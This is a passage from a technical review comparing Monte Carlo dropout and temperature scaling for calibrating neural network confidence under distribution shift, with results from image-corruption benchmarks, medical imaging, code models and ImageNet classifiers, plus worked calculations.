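Reducing the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.072 to 0.043 lowers this score by only 0.003, while a fall in accuracy from 0.50 to 0.47 raises it by 0.029. A drop in accuracy of about three percentage points would therefore be enough to explain the ImageNet result. A poorly chosen dropout rate could easily cause such a drop, since ImageNet was the only dataset without tuning.

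Later experiments confirm that dropout's effect on accuracy under corruption varies from case to case. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) reports results for a wider 28-layer network trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over all corruptions and intensities.

| | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, dropout | ECE, plain | ECE, dropout |
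|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 76.1% | 68.8% | 0.153 | 0.166 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 51.3% | 51.5% | 0.239 | 0.148 |

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 96.0% and 95.9%. Under corruption, the dropout network's accuracy fell seven points more than the plain network's, and its calibration was worse. On CIFAR-100, dropout didn't reduce accuracy and improved the ECE considerably. Dropout's clear advantage on CIFAR-10 in the 2019 study therefore doesn't hold for every network trained on the same images.

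The dropout rate used for prediction also affects calibration. *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications* (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with rates from 10% to 70% and tested each with rates from 0% to 90%. On the most heavily corrupted images, ECE fell quickly as the prediction rate rose, with considerable improvement when it exceeded the training rate by 10 to 50 percentage points. Raising the rate works partly like raising the temperature, because it makes predictions vary more across dropout masks and lowers the average confidence. Some of the difference between dropout and temperature scaling in any benchmark may therefore come from the choice of dropout rate and temperature.

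### Advertising data, where scaling did harm

On Criteo, temperature scaling was worse than no correction on all three measures at all three percentiles. At the median, it raised the ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and the NLL from 0.788 to 0.829.

These numbers imply that the fitted temperature was below 1. With two classes, an infinite temperature gives every prediction a confidence of 0.5 and an NLL of 0.693. The NLL is convex in 1/T, so at any temperature between 1 and infinity it can't exceed the larger of its values at the two ends, which here is 0.788 at T = 1. The scaled model's NLL was higher than that. The network must have been underconfident on clean data, and the correction still raised its confidence when its inputs became less reliable.

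Forecasting 25%, the overall click rate, for every advertisement would give an NLL of 0.562 and a Brier score of 0.375. At the median level of shift, the temperature-scaled model did worse than this constant forecast, scoring 0.829 and 0.391. Dropout did about as well as the constant forecast, scoring 0.577 and 0.373.

Ovadia and colleagues report that the Brier score worsened mostly because reliability declined. Dropout's reliability and resolution both declined more slowly than those of other methods, and its Brier score became better than the ensemble's once more than 60% of the categorical values were random. At the mildest quartile, however, the plain network had the lowest ECE.

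Dropout also ranked clicks above non-clicks better than the plain network did on the shifted data. Temperature scaling can't change that ranking.

### Inputs from unknown classes

Ovadia and colleagues measured how uncertain the models became on inputs with no correct answer. They gave the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, and temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of any method. But a temperature above 1 also raises entropy on familiar images, so high entropy on house numbers doesn't show that the model can tell them apart from animals and vehicles.

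In a text experiment that compared familiar and unfamiliar inputs more directly, a small network learned to assign messages to ten of the 20 Newsgroups discussion groups. The plain version was 95.5% accurate. The experiment then tested the network on messages from the other ten groups, which the paper treats as shifted data, and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Dropout, with a rate of 0.1 and only five passes, separated the familiar messages from both kinds of unfamiliar text more clearly than the plain network did. Temperature scaling did not noticeably raise uncertainty on messages from the other ten groups.

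The genomics test used DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones. The researchers mixed them and checked how often predictions above a given confidence were right, counting any prediction for a sequence from an unknown class as wrong. Dropout did better than temperature scaling, and both did better than the plain network. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

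In a preliminary test on rotated and sideways-shifted handwritten digits, the best method was instead variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight. Nearly every method except the plain network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling. Variational inference then proved hard to train on larger problems, and the methods ranked differently in other tests. With most methods, the digit classifiers gave confident answers when they received images of letters.

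### Dropout in the last layer only

Last-layer dropout switches off units only just before the final layer. The earlier layers run once, so extra passes cost very little.

It was also less informative. Its uncertainty was similar to full dropout's on familiar text but lower on unfamiliar text. The variance formula in the previous section may explain this, since predictions under such masks barely differ when many units each contribute a little to the margin.

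In Ovadia and colleagues' tables for shifted CIFAR-10 images, last-layer dropout had worse ECE than the plain network at all three percentiles (0.136 against 0.127 at the median), but slightly better median Brier score and NLL. On ImageNet, it beat the plain network on all three metrics at every percentile, and its median ECE was almost the same as temperature scaling's. The tables therefore only partly support the paper's statement that last-layer dropout performed worse than the plain network on shifted images.

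### How many passes, and what they cost

The image tests averaged predictions over 128 dropout passes, but far fewer would have been enough. On CIFAR-10 images with increasing blur, Ovadia and colleagues found that more passes improved the Brier score, but the gains diminished beyond five.

This follows from the arithmetic of averaging. For a given input, let V be the variance of the predicted probabilities across masks, summed over the classes. The expected Brier score with S passes is then

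$$\text{Brier}_S = \text{Brier}_\infty + \frac{V}{S}$$

Compared with one pass, five passes remove 80% of the excess over an unlimited number of passes, ten remove 90%, and 128 remove 99%. The formula also explains why more passes made little difference to last-layer dropout, since V is small when the masks mostly agree.

The paper compares costs in terms of m, the computation or storage for one full network, and d, the part needed for the last layer. For k passes or k ensemble members they are:

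| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | m | m |
| Temperature scaling | m | m |
| Last-layer dropout | m + (k − 1)d | m |
| Dropout | km | m |
| Ensemble | km | km |

Temperature scaling adds a single run over the calibration set. Five-pass dropout and a five-member ensemble each take five times the computation of a plain prediction, and the ensemble also takes five times the storage. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit of larger ones. If the last layer accounts for 1% of the computation, 128 passes of last-layer dropout take only 2.3 times the computation of a plain prediction.

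Doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks did not improve their accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption, so extra capacity alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage.

### Graded corruption in 2026

Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* later merged the 2019 benchmark into a larger collection, with more thorough tuning and 19 methods, including Monte Carlo dropout. The recent studies below test only one of the two methods, so they update the 2019 comparison but don't repeat it.

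*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest update for dropout. It follows the 2019 protocol with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at the highest level of corruption.

| Severity 5 | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 55.8% | 0.323 | 2.55 |
| Dropout | 57.8% | 0.251 | 2.05 |
| Ensemble | 57.5% | 0.206 | 1.68 |

Dropout improved all three measures, but an ECE of 0.251 is still very high. If the network was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.96 on clean images and 0.83 on corrupted ones, so confidence fell by about 0.13 while accuracy fell by 0.36.

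Zamyatin and colleagues measured disagreement between dropout passes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is closely related to mutual information. It rose from 0.022 on clean images to 0.088 on corrupted ones and 0.122 on photographs of house numbers. The masks therefore disagreed more on unfamiliar images, unlike in some of the small tests in the previous section, but not by enough to bring confidence down to the level of accuracy. Dropout also did not help to detect the house numbers. Its AUROC for telling them from familiar images was 0.884, compared with 0.893 for the plain network, and the uncertainty intervals overlap.

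*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* reports results for temperature scaling at every severity. The paper tests a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on corrupted CIFAR-100 images after fitting the temperature on clean ones.

| Severity | ECE, plain | ECE, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 15.7% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 19.9% |
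| 4 | 26.7% | 23.6% |
| 5 | 33.0% | 29.3% |

Temperature scaling removed between 11% and 13% of the calibration error in every row. This is a weak test of the method under shift, because temperature scaling barely worked even on clean images. Guo and colleagues reduced a CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 1.26% in 2017, so a remaining ECE of 9.4% suggests a poor fit or a problem that one temperature can't correct.

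Lehmann and colleagues found that temperature scaling could not restore the calibration of satellite image classifiers on corrupted images. They tested 16 pretrained networks on four datasets, adding simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels, and fitted each temperature on 400 clean images. Scaling lowered the ECE on clean images. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

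At the highest level of cloud, scaling still improved the NLL but made the ECE worse. If a study reports only one of these measures, whether scaling appears to help depends on which one it reports.

Lehmann and colleagues also checked whether calibration on clean images predicts calibration on corrupted ones. They ranked the 16 networks by ECE before and after corruption and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.07 at the third level of cloud. The estimate is imprecise with only 16 networks, but τ fell as severity rose for all three kinds of corruption. This agrees with the 2019 finding that good calibration on ordinary test data usually doesn't carry over to shifted data.

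Accuracy-type measures don't reliably show when calibration gets worse. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested medical image models on corrupted images and found that they could still rank the classes well while their probabilities got worse. For one model on retinal photographs, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. Across 43 combinations of model and dataset, loss of class discrimination and loss of calibration had a correlation of only 0.63.

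In the 2019 tables, temperature scaling made results worse only on Criteo. With newer image classifiers, it can also make results worse on photographs, as Hekler and colleagues found for an underconfident network under strong corruption.

### A vision-language model in low light

The food-photograph test by Ferdous also added corruption in steps. It applied six kinds of corruption, meant to resemble phone-camera faults, to 100 photographs. Each kind had three levels, which made 19 conditions including the clean images.

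The temperature scaling experiment used only Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence, not its word probabilities. A temperature of 0.50, fitted on clean images, improved ECE in 14 conditions and worsened it in five.

| Condition | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Reduced resolution, level 2 | 0.95 | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| Glare, level 2 | 0.93 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
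| Motion blur, level 3 | 0.93 | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| Glare, level 3 | 0.87 | 0.055 | 0.116 |
| Low light, level 3 | 0.22 | 0.650 | 0.756 |

Accuracy explains almost the whole pattern. Confidence was always close to 0.90 before scaling, and a temperature of 0.50 raises that to 0.988. This change brings confidence closer to accuracy when accuracy is above the midpoint of the two values, about 0.94, and moves it further away when accuracy is below. All five conditions that got worse had an accuracy of 0.93 or less. Level 2 glare was the only condition below the midpoint that improved, by 0.004.

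Temperature scaling helped in most conditions because most of the damage hardly affected the model's accuracy. The experiment doesn't show how scaling would have worked on the word probabilities, which also needed correcting in severe low light (unscaled ECE 0.606).

Scaling did slightly less well on the Brier score than on ECE. The Brier score improved in 12 conditions, stayed the same in one and got worse in six. With 100 images per condition, a difference of one or two errors could reverse the smaller changes, but not the rise from 0.590 to 0.742 in severe low light.

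### What synthetic corruption leaves out

Corrupting a test set changes only the pixels. The objects, their proportions and the annotators stay the same. A photograph taken at night differs from a daytime photograph darkened by a program, because people also photograph different things at night, from different distances and with different cameras. Both Ferdous and Lehmann et al. caution that their corruptions only approximate real conditions.

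The severity levels don't form a common scale across datasets. Lehmann and colleagues adjusted cloud opacity to each dataset and noise strength to each type of sensor. They used the same motion blur everywhere, but a blur of the same number of pixels covers a different distance on the ground in each dataset. Level 3 therefore means roughly comparable damage within a dataset, but it may refer to quite different shifts in two studies.

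Severe corruption can also destroy the information needed to answer. With the strongest sensor noise, the satellite classifiers' accuracy fell to 0.08, close to guessing. At that accuracy, no confidence score could identify many correct answers, and a method should give every image very low confidence. Its score then depends mostly on whether it detects that the image is useless, which is a different ability from estimating confidence for a slightly blurred photograph.

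Some corruptions in a benchmark may also have appeared in training, because many networks learn from photographs that engineers have blurred or recoloured to make the networks more robust. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this overlap as one possible reason why networks pretrained on everyday photographs stayed better calibrated under corruption than those pretrained on satellite images.

A benchmark weights every corruption equally, but a real system encounters some corruptions more often than others. In the 2019 results for CIFAR-10, dropout's calibration lead over temperature scaling was 0.015 at the median but only 0.001 at the 25th percentile. A camera that is slightly out of focus most of the time and badly obscured once a year would spend nearly all its time in the range where dropout was about as well calibrated as temperature scaling but took several times as much computation to run.

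## Studies on data from new hospitals, cameras and text sources

Studies of natural shift, such as a move to another hospital, are harder to interpret than corruption benchmarks because several things change at once. These studies also rarely compare the two methods. Of those below, two test temperature scaling without Monte Carlo dropout, three test dropout without temperature scaling, and only one, on a code model, runs both on the same network.

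### Eight image classification tasks

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on data from different sources.

| Task | Classes | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 2 | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | United States | India and France |
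| Breast density | 4 | One mammography scanner | Five other scanners, and another image type from the first |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Hospitals 1 to 3 | Hospitals 4 and 5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | Known locations | New locations |
| Everyday objects | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, sketches, paintings and other drawings |
| Two sets of broad categories | 17 and 30 | Some varieties of each class | Other varieties |

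The study combined five ways of training a network with ten post-hoc methods, which correct its probabilities after training. Some of the post-hoc methods also used photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks. For temperature scaling, this means adding the textures to the calibration set with a target that makes every class equally likely, then fitting the temperature T to the mixture. There were about a tenth as many textures as ordinary calibration images.

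Using the extra texture images mattered more than the choice of method. On all eight tasks, methods that used textures had the best ECE and Brier scores on the shifted data. Temperature scaling without textures did worse than these, but not significantly worse than more elaborate methods without textures. With textures, it did at least as well as energy-based calibration, which was designed for shifted data and computes a separate temperature for each input.

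The earlier two-class example suggests why unrelated images help. The network is right on 90 of 100 calibration images, each with a margin of 4.39, and the best temperature is 2. Now add ten textures to which the network also gives a margin of 4.39. The best confidence for the mixture is

$$\frac{100(0.9)+10(0.5)}{110}=0.864$$

which requires a temperature of 2.38. On the blurred images from that example, where accuracy is 0.60, confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.76. On clean images it falls from 0.90 to 0.86, so the network is now slightly underconfident there. If the network had given the textures a margin of zero, they wouldn't have changed the temperature at all.

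Adding textures therefore lowers confidence on familiar data as well as shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off between calibration on familiar data and calibration on shifted data in five of the eight tasks.

The best training method without post-hoc correction also discourages high confidence. It combines label smoothing, which spreads 5% of the target probability evenly over all classes, with entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading out its predictions. This combination had the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On the two sets of broad categories, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique was as consistent alone, and after post-hoc correction, no training method consistently beat ordinary training.

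These results largely held for networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whatever the post-hoc method. On six of the eight tasks, temperature scaling with textures gave them the best calibration averaged across familiar and shifted data.

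Ensembles of three networks were an exception. Adding textures often worsened their calibration, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough. Under shift, scaling each member before averaging worked better than scaling the average. Scaling the average fits it to familiar data, which can undo the drop in confidence that averaging provides.

### Chest X-rays from a second hospital

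*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* reports a case where temperature scaling raised the networks' confidence because they were underconfident on the calibration data. Two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, were trained on 191,027 CheXpert images to recognise pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). A separate temperature was fitted for each network and condition on 202 CheXpert images, and the networks were then tested on about 1,800 images from MIMIC-CXR.

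| Network and condition | T | ECE before | ECE after | Confidence on errors before | Confidence on errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.702 | 0.741 |

The changes in ECE are small compared with their confidence intervals. The Brier score got slightly worse in three cases and stayed the same in the fourth. Mean confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four.

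A temperature below 1 raises every confidence, so that last result is not very surprising. However, the higher confidence brought no clear gain in calibration at the second hospital, and it could let errors go unreviewed. If a clinic sent every prediction with confidence below 0.75 to a radiologist, a wrong effusion prediction at ResNet's average confidence would go to the radiologist before scaling but not after.

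The temperatures themselves are uncertain because the calibration set was so small. The curvature of the NLL determines how precisely N examples can fix 1/T. With two classes, the usual large-sample approximation gives

$$\frac{\text{standard error of } 1/T}{1/T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.44\,N}}$$

For 202 images the bound is 0.11. Even in the best case, the 95% interval for ResNet's pneumothorax temperature of 0.805 would run from about 0.67 to 1.02, so the network may not have needed higher confidence. The real interval is probably wider, because the best case requires every image to have a moderate margin. Also, at the 3.5% frequency the paper gives for CheXpert, only about seven of the 202 images showed a pneumothorax. Roschewitz and colleagues had 23,086 validation images for the same pair of collections, which reduces the bound to 0.01.

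The underconfidence may come partly from the labels. CheXpert marks some findings as uncertain, and the researchers counted all of these as positive in training. A network trained on such labels may be less confident on some images than it would be if the labels were clearer. The effusion results also suggest that the networks' calibration errors were not all in one direction. Raising every confidence left ResNet's ECE at 0.181, so the gap between confidence and accuracy must have shrunk in some bins and grown in others.

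### Dropout on eye images from another country

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) tested networks trained on retinal photographs from the United States on photographs from India. The networks predicted whether a patient had diabetic eye disease that needed attention, and the dropout version averaged five forward passes. The researchers then removed the most uncertain cases, as a clinic might by referring them to a specialist, and measured performance on the rest.

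| Cases referred | AUC, US | Accuracy, US | AUC, India | Accuracy, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 90.9% | 0.940 | 86.8% |
| 50% | 0.953 | 97.4% | 0.874 | 88.1% |
| 70% | 0.974 | 98.1% | 0.653 | 88.2% |

The AUC in this table is the chance that the network assigns a higher disease probability to a random diseased eye than to a random healthy one, so it differs from the failure AUROC. Before any referral, the AUC was higher in India than in the United States. Someone who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the network had adapted well.

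In the United States, referring 70% of cases cut the error rate among the rest from 9.1% to 1.9%. In India it fell only from 13.2% to 11.8%, so dropout's uncertainty barely separated right from wrong predictions there. The AUC fell much further because a confident mistake ranks a diseased eye near the bottom or a healthy one near the top, and the referrals had removed most of the cases in between.

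Dropout still did better than the plain network, whose AUC in India fell to 0.554 after the same referrals. The best single network in India used variational inference and had an AUC of 0.930 after 70% referral, although it had been among the weakest methods in the United States.

Dropout did much better on a second shift in the same benchmark, where networks trained only on eyes with no more than moderate disease had to recognise severe cases. It reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of them, while the plain network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. Both tests used retinal photographs and the same type of network, so dropout's performance on one natural shift is a poor guide to its performance on another.

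### From CT to MRI scans

A change of imaging technology is a larger shift. In *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024) trained networks to label 15 abdominal organs in CT scans, then tested them on MRI scans. Each network assigns a class to every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. The dropout version averaged its predictions over 20 passes.

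The plain network had an ECE of 0.004 on CT scans and 0.064 on the new MRI scans, where its NLL was 0.72. Dropout at a rate of 0.05 reduced the ECE on MRI scans by about a tenth, to 0.058, and the NLL to 0.57. An ensemble of 20 networks did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.056 and an NLL of 0.55.

None of the methods gave the MRI scans high entropy, so a rule that rejected uncertain scans would have accepted many of them. A higher dropout rate would have made the masks disagree more, but it also made the network less accurate. On CT scans, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true organs, from 0.872 to 0.811.

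These ECE values may be misleadingly low if they include background voxels, which make up most of a scan and are easy to label. The CT test set also had only ten scans, and errors within a scan tend to occur together, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of voxels.

### Changed class frequencies, labels and sample sizes

Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, used 1,378 carotid ultrasound images to develop networks that predict whether a patient is at high cardiovascular risk. They then tested the networks on 87 images from a hospital in Athens. Performance dropped, though such drops can be hard to interpret: failure AUROC fell from 0.593 to 0.547 for the dropout network and from 0.751 to 0.445 for an ensemble.

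The share of high-risk images rose from 27% in the first collection to 77% in the second. Such a change can spoil calibration even if high-risk and low-risk arteries look exactly the same in both hospitals. Write π for the old share of high-risk cases and π′ for the new one. By Bayes' rule, the correct log-odds of high risk change by the same amount for every image:

$$\text{new log-odds}=\text{old log-odds}+\ln\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

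For the carotid data, the constant added to the log-odds is 2.23. Suppose a calibrated network predicts that an artery is low-risk with confidence 0.80. At the second hospital, only 30% of such predictions would be right, while 97% of high-risk predictions with the same confidence would be right. The network is now overconfident in its low-risk predictions and underconfident in its high-risk ones. No temperature can correct both, because temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds and can't add a constant. Monte Carlo dropout doesn't add the constant either, because its masks don't depend on how common each class is at the new hospital.

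A smaller change of this kind can make calibration look better. In the chest X-ray study, pneumothorax was more common in MIMIC-CXR (5.9%) than in CheXpert (3.5%), and ResNet's ECE fell from 0.080 on CheXpert to 0.022 on MIMIC-CXR. The higher frequency may have made up for the network's underconfidence, according to the paper. Band and colleagues checked for such effects and found that class proportions did not explain the higher AUC on the Indian images.

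The meaning of the labels changed too. In the first carotid collection, "high risk" meant that the patient had a cardiovascular event by the first examination or within three years of it. In the second, it meant that the patient had symptoms or that the artery had narrowed by more than 70%. The same patient could be labeled differently under the two definitions, and a confidence score can't be expected to predict errors that come from such a change.

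Small sample sizes are a third difficulty. With 87 images, a failure AUROC near 0.55 has a standard error of at least 0.06, so the dropout result is consistent with both no change and chance-level performance. Small samples also inflate the ECE, because random gaps in either direction add to it. If 202 images fall evenly into 15 bins, each bin has about 13, and a perfectly calibrated bin with an accuracy of 0.8 would show an average gap of 0.09 from sampling noise alone. With 1,816 images, the gap would be about 0.03. Part of ResNet's apparent improvement on pneumothorax may therefore come from the larger test set.

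Sarafi and colleagues conclude that dropout handles shift better than ensembles do, but their comparison can't isolate the method because the ensemble combined three other types of network. The dropout network was more uncertain on unfamiliar images. Its uncertainty separated the two hospitals' images fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.793, and carotid from breast ultrasound with an AUROC of 0.959. However, it was a weak indicator of which predictions were wrong.

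### Code from other projects, authors and dates

In *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling on CodeLlama-7B, a language model for programming. They fine-tuned it on Java code for two tasks, filling in missing code and naming a function from its contents. They then tested it on later versions of the same software, on other projects and on code by other programmers, with three levels of each shift.

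Both methods were among the best at reducing the ECE and kept confidence more closely related to accuracy than the plain model did. An ensemble lowered the ECE only slightly, although ensembles had been the best-calibrated method on corrupted images in 2019. Dropout also improved the predictions themselves, which temperature scaling can't do. The table shows the code completion results. The F-1 score combines the share of predicted pieces that are right with the share of correct pieces the model finds.

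| | Plain | Temperature scaling | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1, code from other dates | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| F-1, other projects | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| F-1, other authors | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| AUROC for detecting a very different project | 0.700 | 0.707 | 0.693 to 0.731 |
| Time per snippet, milliseconds | 0.27 | 0.61 | 25.85 |

The F-1 scores are averages over the familiar data and the three levels of shift. The range for dropout covers three ways of turning its passes into an uncertainty score. On the function-naming task, dropout had a clearer lead in detecting the very different project, with an AUROC between 0.648 and 0.678, against 0.602 for temperature scaling and 0.596 for the plain model. Temperature scaling's small gain over the plain model may not come from the temperature, because Li and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy for temperature scaling and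 by the highest probability for the plain model.

In total, Monte Carlo dropout took 94 times as long to run as the plain model, and temperature scaling took about twice as long. Nearly half of temperature scaling's time went into fitting the temperature T, which only has to be done once.

Li and colleagues also departed from the usual dropout procedure by averaging logits instead of probabilities over the passes. This removes much of the drop in confidence that averaging probabilities gives when predictions differ between passes. The study therefore can't show how well standard Monte Carlo dropout would have calibrated the model.

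A larger natural shift doesn't always reduce performance more, either. The researchers ranked the shifts by how much the mix of code tokens differed from the training data. By this measure, the strongest shift between projects was about six times as large as the strongest shift between dates (1.99 against 0.32). Yet on code completion, the project shift lowered the plain model's F-1 by 3.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the date shift.

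*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) also applies both methods to CodeLlama-7B and six other code models used to find bugs and security holes. The training and test examples come from the same datasets, so the study doesn't test how the methods compare under distribution shift.

### Whether large language models have dropout to switch on

Monte Carlo dropout needs a network trained with dropout, and most large language models no longer are. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. The dropout rate was 0.5 when the method was introduced in 2012 and 0.1 in the language models BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). The reports on Meta's more recent LLaMA models don't mention dropout.

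During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a large language model is usually trained on each text only once, so dropout has little overfitting to prevent. To test whether dropout still helps, Liu, Bauer and Manning pretrained a version of BERT and two versions of Pythia, a text-generating model, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They compared no dropout with dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.3. The models without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training was also worse than leaving it out.

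The models tested are small by current standards, and leading companies rarely publish details such as whether they use dropout in pretraining their closed models. But they have little reason to use it if it makes the models worse.

Someone with access to the weights could still switch off random units in a model trained without dropout. The outputs would vary, but the Bayesian argument would not apply, because it depends on the training loss including the random masks. The variation would only show how sensitive the model is to losing units.

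Fine-tuning is a better time to use dropout, because it often goes through a small dataset several times, which makes overfitting a risk again. Liu, Bauer and Manning switched dropout on when they fine-tuned BERT, including the versions pretrained without it. CodeLlama belongs to the LLaMA family, so the dropout in Li and colleagues' experiment presumably also came from fine-tuning. A team that builds a classifier on an open model can therefore use Monte Carlo dropout. But Liu, Bauer and Manning measured performance, not uncertainty, so their results don't show whether a short period of fine-tuning is enough to make disagreement between dropout masks informative.

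People who use a model only through a company's online service can't switch its units off, so they can't use Monte Carlo dropout. They can ask the same question several times and compare the answers, but those answers differ because the model picks its words at random, with the same weights each time. Temperature scaling needs only the probabilities of the possible answers, or a confidence stated in words, as in the MedGemma study, so it can still be used with many current language models when Monte Carlo dropout can't.

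## Which method ranks errors better

Neither method reliably improves the ranking of errors. With two classes, temperature scaling can't change the order of predictions. With more classes it can, but studies disagree about whether this helps. Monte Carlo dropout can change the order in either case, and whether it helps depends on the network, the data and the score used for ranking.

### How a temperature can reorder predictions

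With two classes, a larger margin gives a higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more, confidence depends on the top logit's lead over each of the others, and changing T changes how much each lead counts. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* gives an example with three classes:

| | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
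| Second input | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has higher confidence than the second at T = 1 but lower confidence at T = 3. Their order reverses at about T = 1.7.

The first input's top logit leads both of the others by 1. The second input's top logit leads one rival by only 0.1 and the other by 3. At low temperatures the closest rival matters most, which favours the first input. At high temperatures, with K classes and leads g, the confidence is approximately

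$$\frac{1}{K}+\frac{\sum_j g_j}{K^2\,T}$$

so the total lead decides the order. It is 2 for the first input and 3.1 for the second.

A swap improves the failure AUROC only if it moves a correct prediction above an incorrect one. Suppose a classifier is right on 36,000 of 45,000 test images. There are then 324 million pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction. To raise the failure AUROC by 0.01, a net 3.24 million of these pairs would have to switch into the right order.

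According to the same paper, temperature scaling can reorder only a vanishingly small share of inputs, because any two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures. This argument is incomplete because each pair may change places at a different temperature, and moving from T = 1 to the fitted temperature could pass many of these points. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the order changes.

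### Results on 523 ImageNet classifiers

In the largest experiment, Galil and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of their 523 classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet images and tested it on the other 45,000. Temperature scaling raised the failure AUROC of most classifiers. The classifiers that improved tended to have temperatures below 1, while those with temperatures above 1 tended to get worse.

Galil and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but the large number of classes may be part of the reason. Suppose the top logit leads the runner-up by 2 and each of the other 998 classes by 8. At T = 1, the runner-up adds 0.14 to the sum that lowers the confidence, and the 998 unlikely classes together add 0.33. At T = 0.8, they add 0.08 and 0.05. A temperature below 1 therefore makes confidence depend more on the runner-up and less on the many unlikely classes. If most errors are confusions between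 two similar classes, this should improve the ranking.

Monte Carlo dropout, by contrast, lowered the failure AUROC of all 11 networks that Galil and colleagues tested with 30 passes. The networks came from two older families, MobileNet and VGG. The drops averaged 0.017 and ranged from 0.007 in the large version of MobileNetV3 to 0.023 in an 11-layer VGG network. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.22 percentage points, so a change in the number of errors is unlikely to be the cause.

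These drops are small compared with the differences between networks. The failure AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 across the 523 classifiers. Someone who needs a good ranking may gain more from choosing another network than from adding either method.

### Dropout or entropy

In their dropout test, Galil and colleagues changed the ranking score as well as applying dropout. They ranked the plain networks' predictions by confidence but the dropout networks' predictions by the entropy of the averaged probabilities. These scores can give very different orders when there are more than two classes, though they give the same order for two.

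In a problem with 100 classes, a prediction with a confidence of 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 all on one rival class has an entropy of 0.67. A prediction with a confidence of 0.8 and the remaining 0.2 spread evenly over the other 99 classes has an entropy of 1.42. The first prediction therefore ranks as more certain by entropy, although the second is more likely to be right if the probabilities are calibrated.

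Jaeger and colleagues tested both scores with and without dropout, which separates the effect of the score from the effect of dropout. The table shows their results for a convolutional network on clean CIFAR-100 images. The numbers are areas under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

| | Ranked by confidence | Ranked by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 70.2 | 77.0 |
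| Dropout, 50 passes | 67.0 | 72.4 |

Dropout improved the results with both confidence and entropy, but entropy did worse than confidence whether or not dropout was used. Comparing confidence without dropout to entropy with dropout, as in the ImageNet comparison, would therefore make dropout look harmful, with the result going from 70.2 to 72.4.

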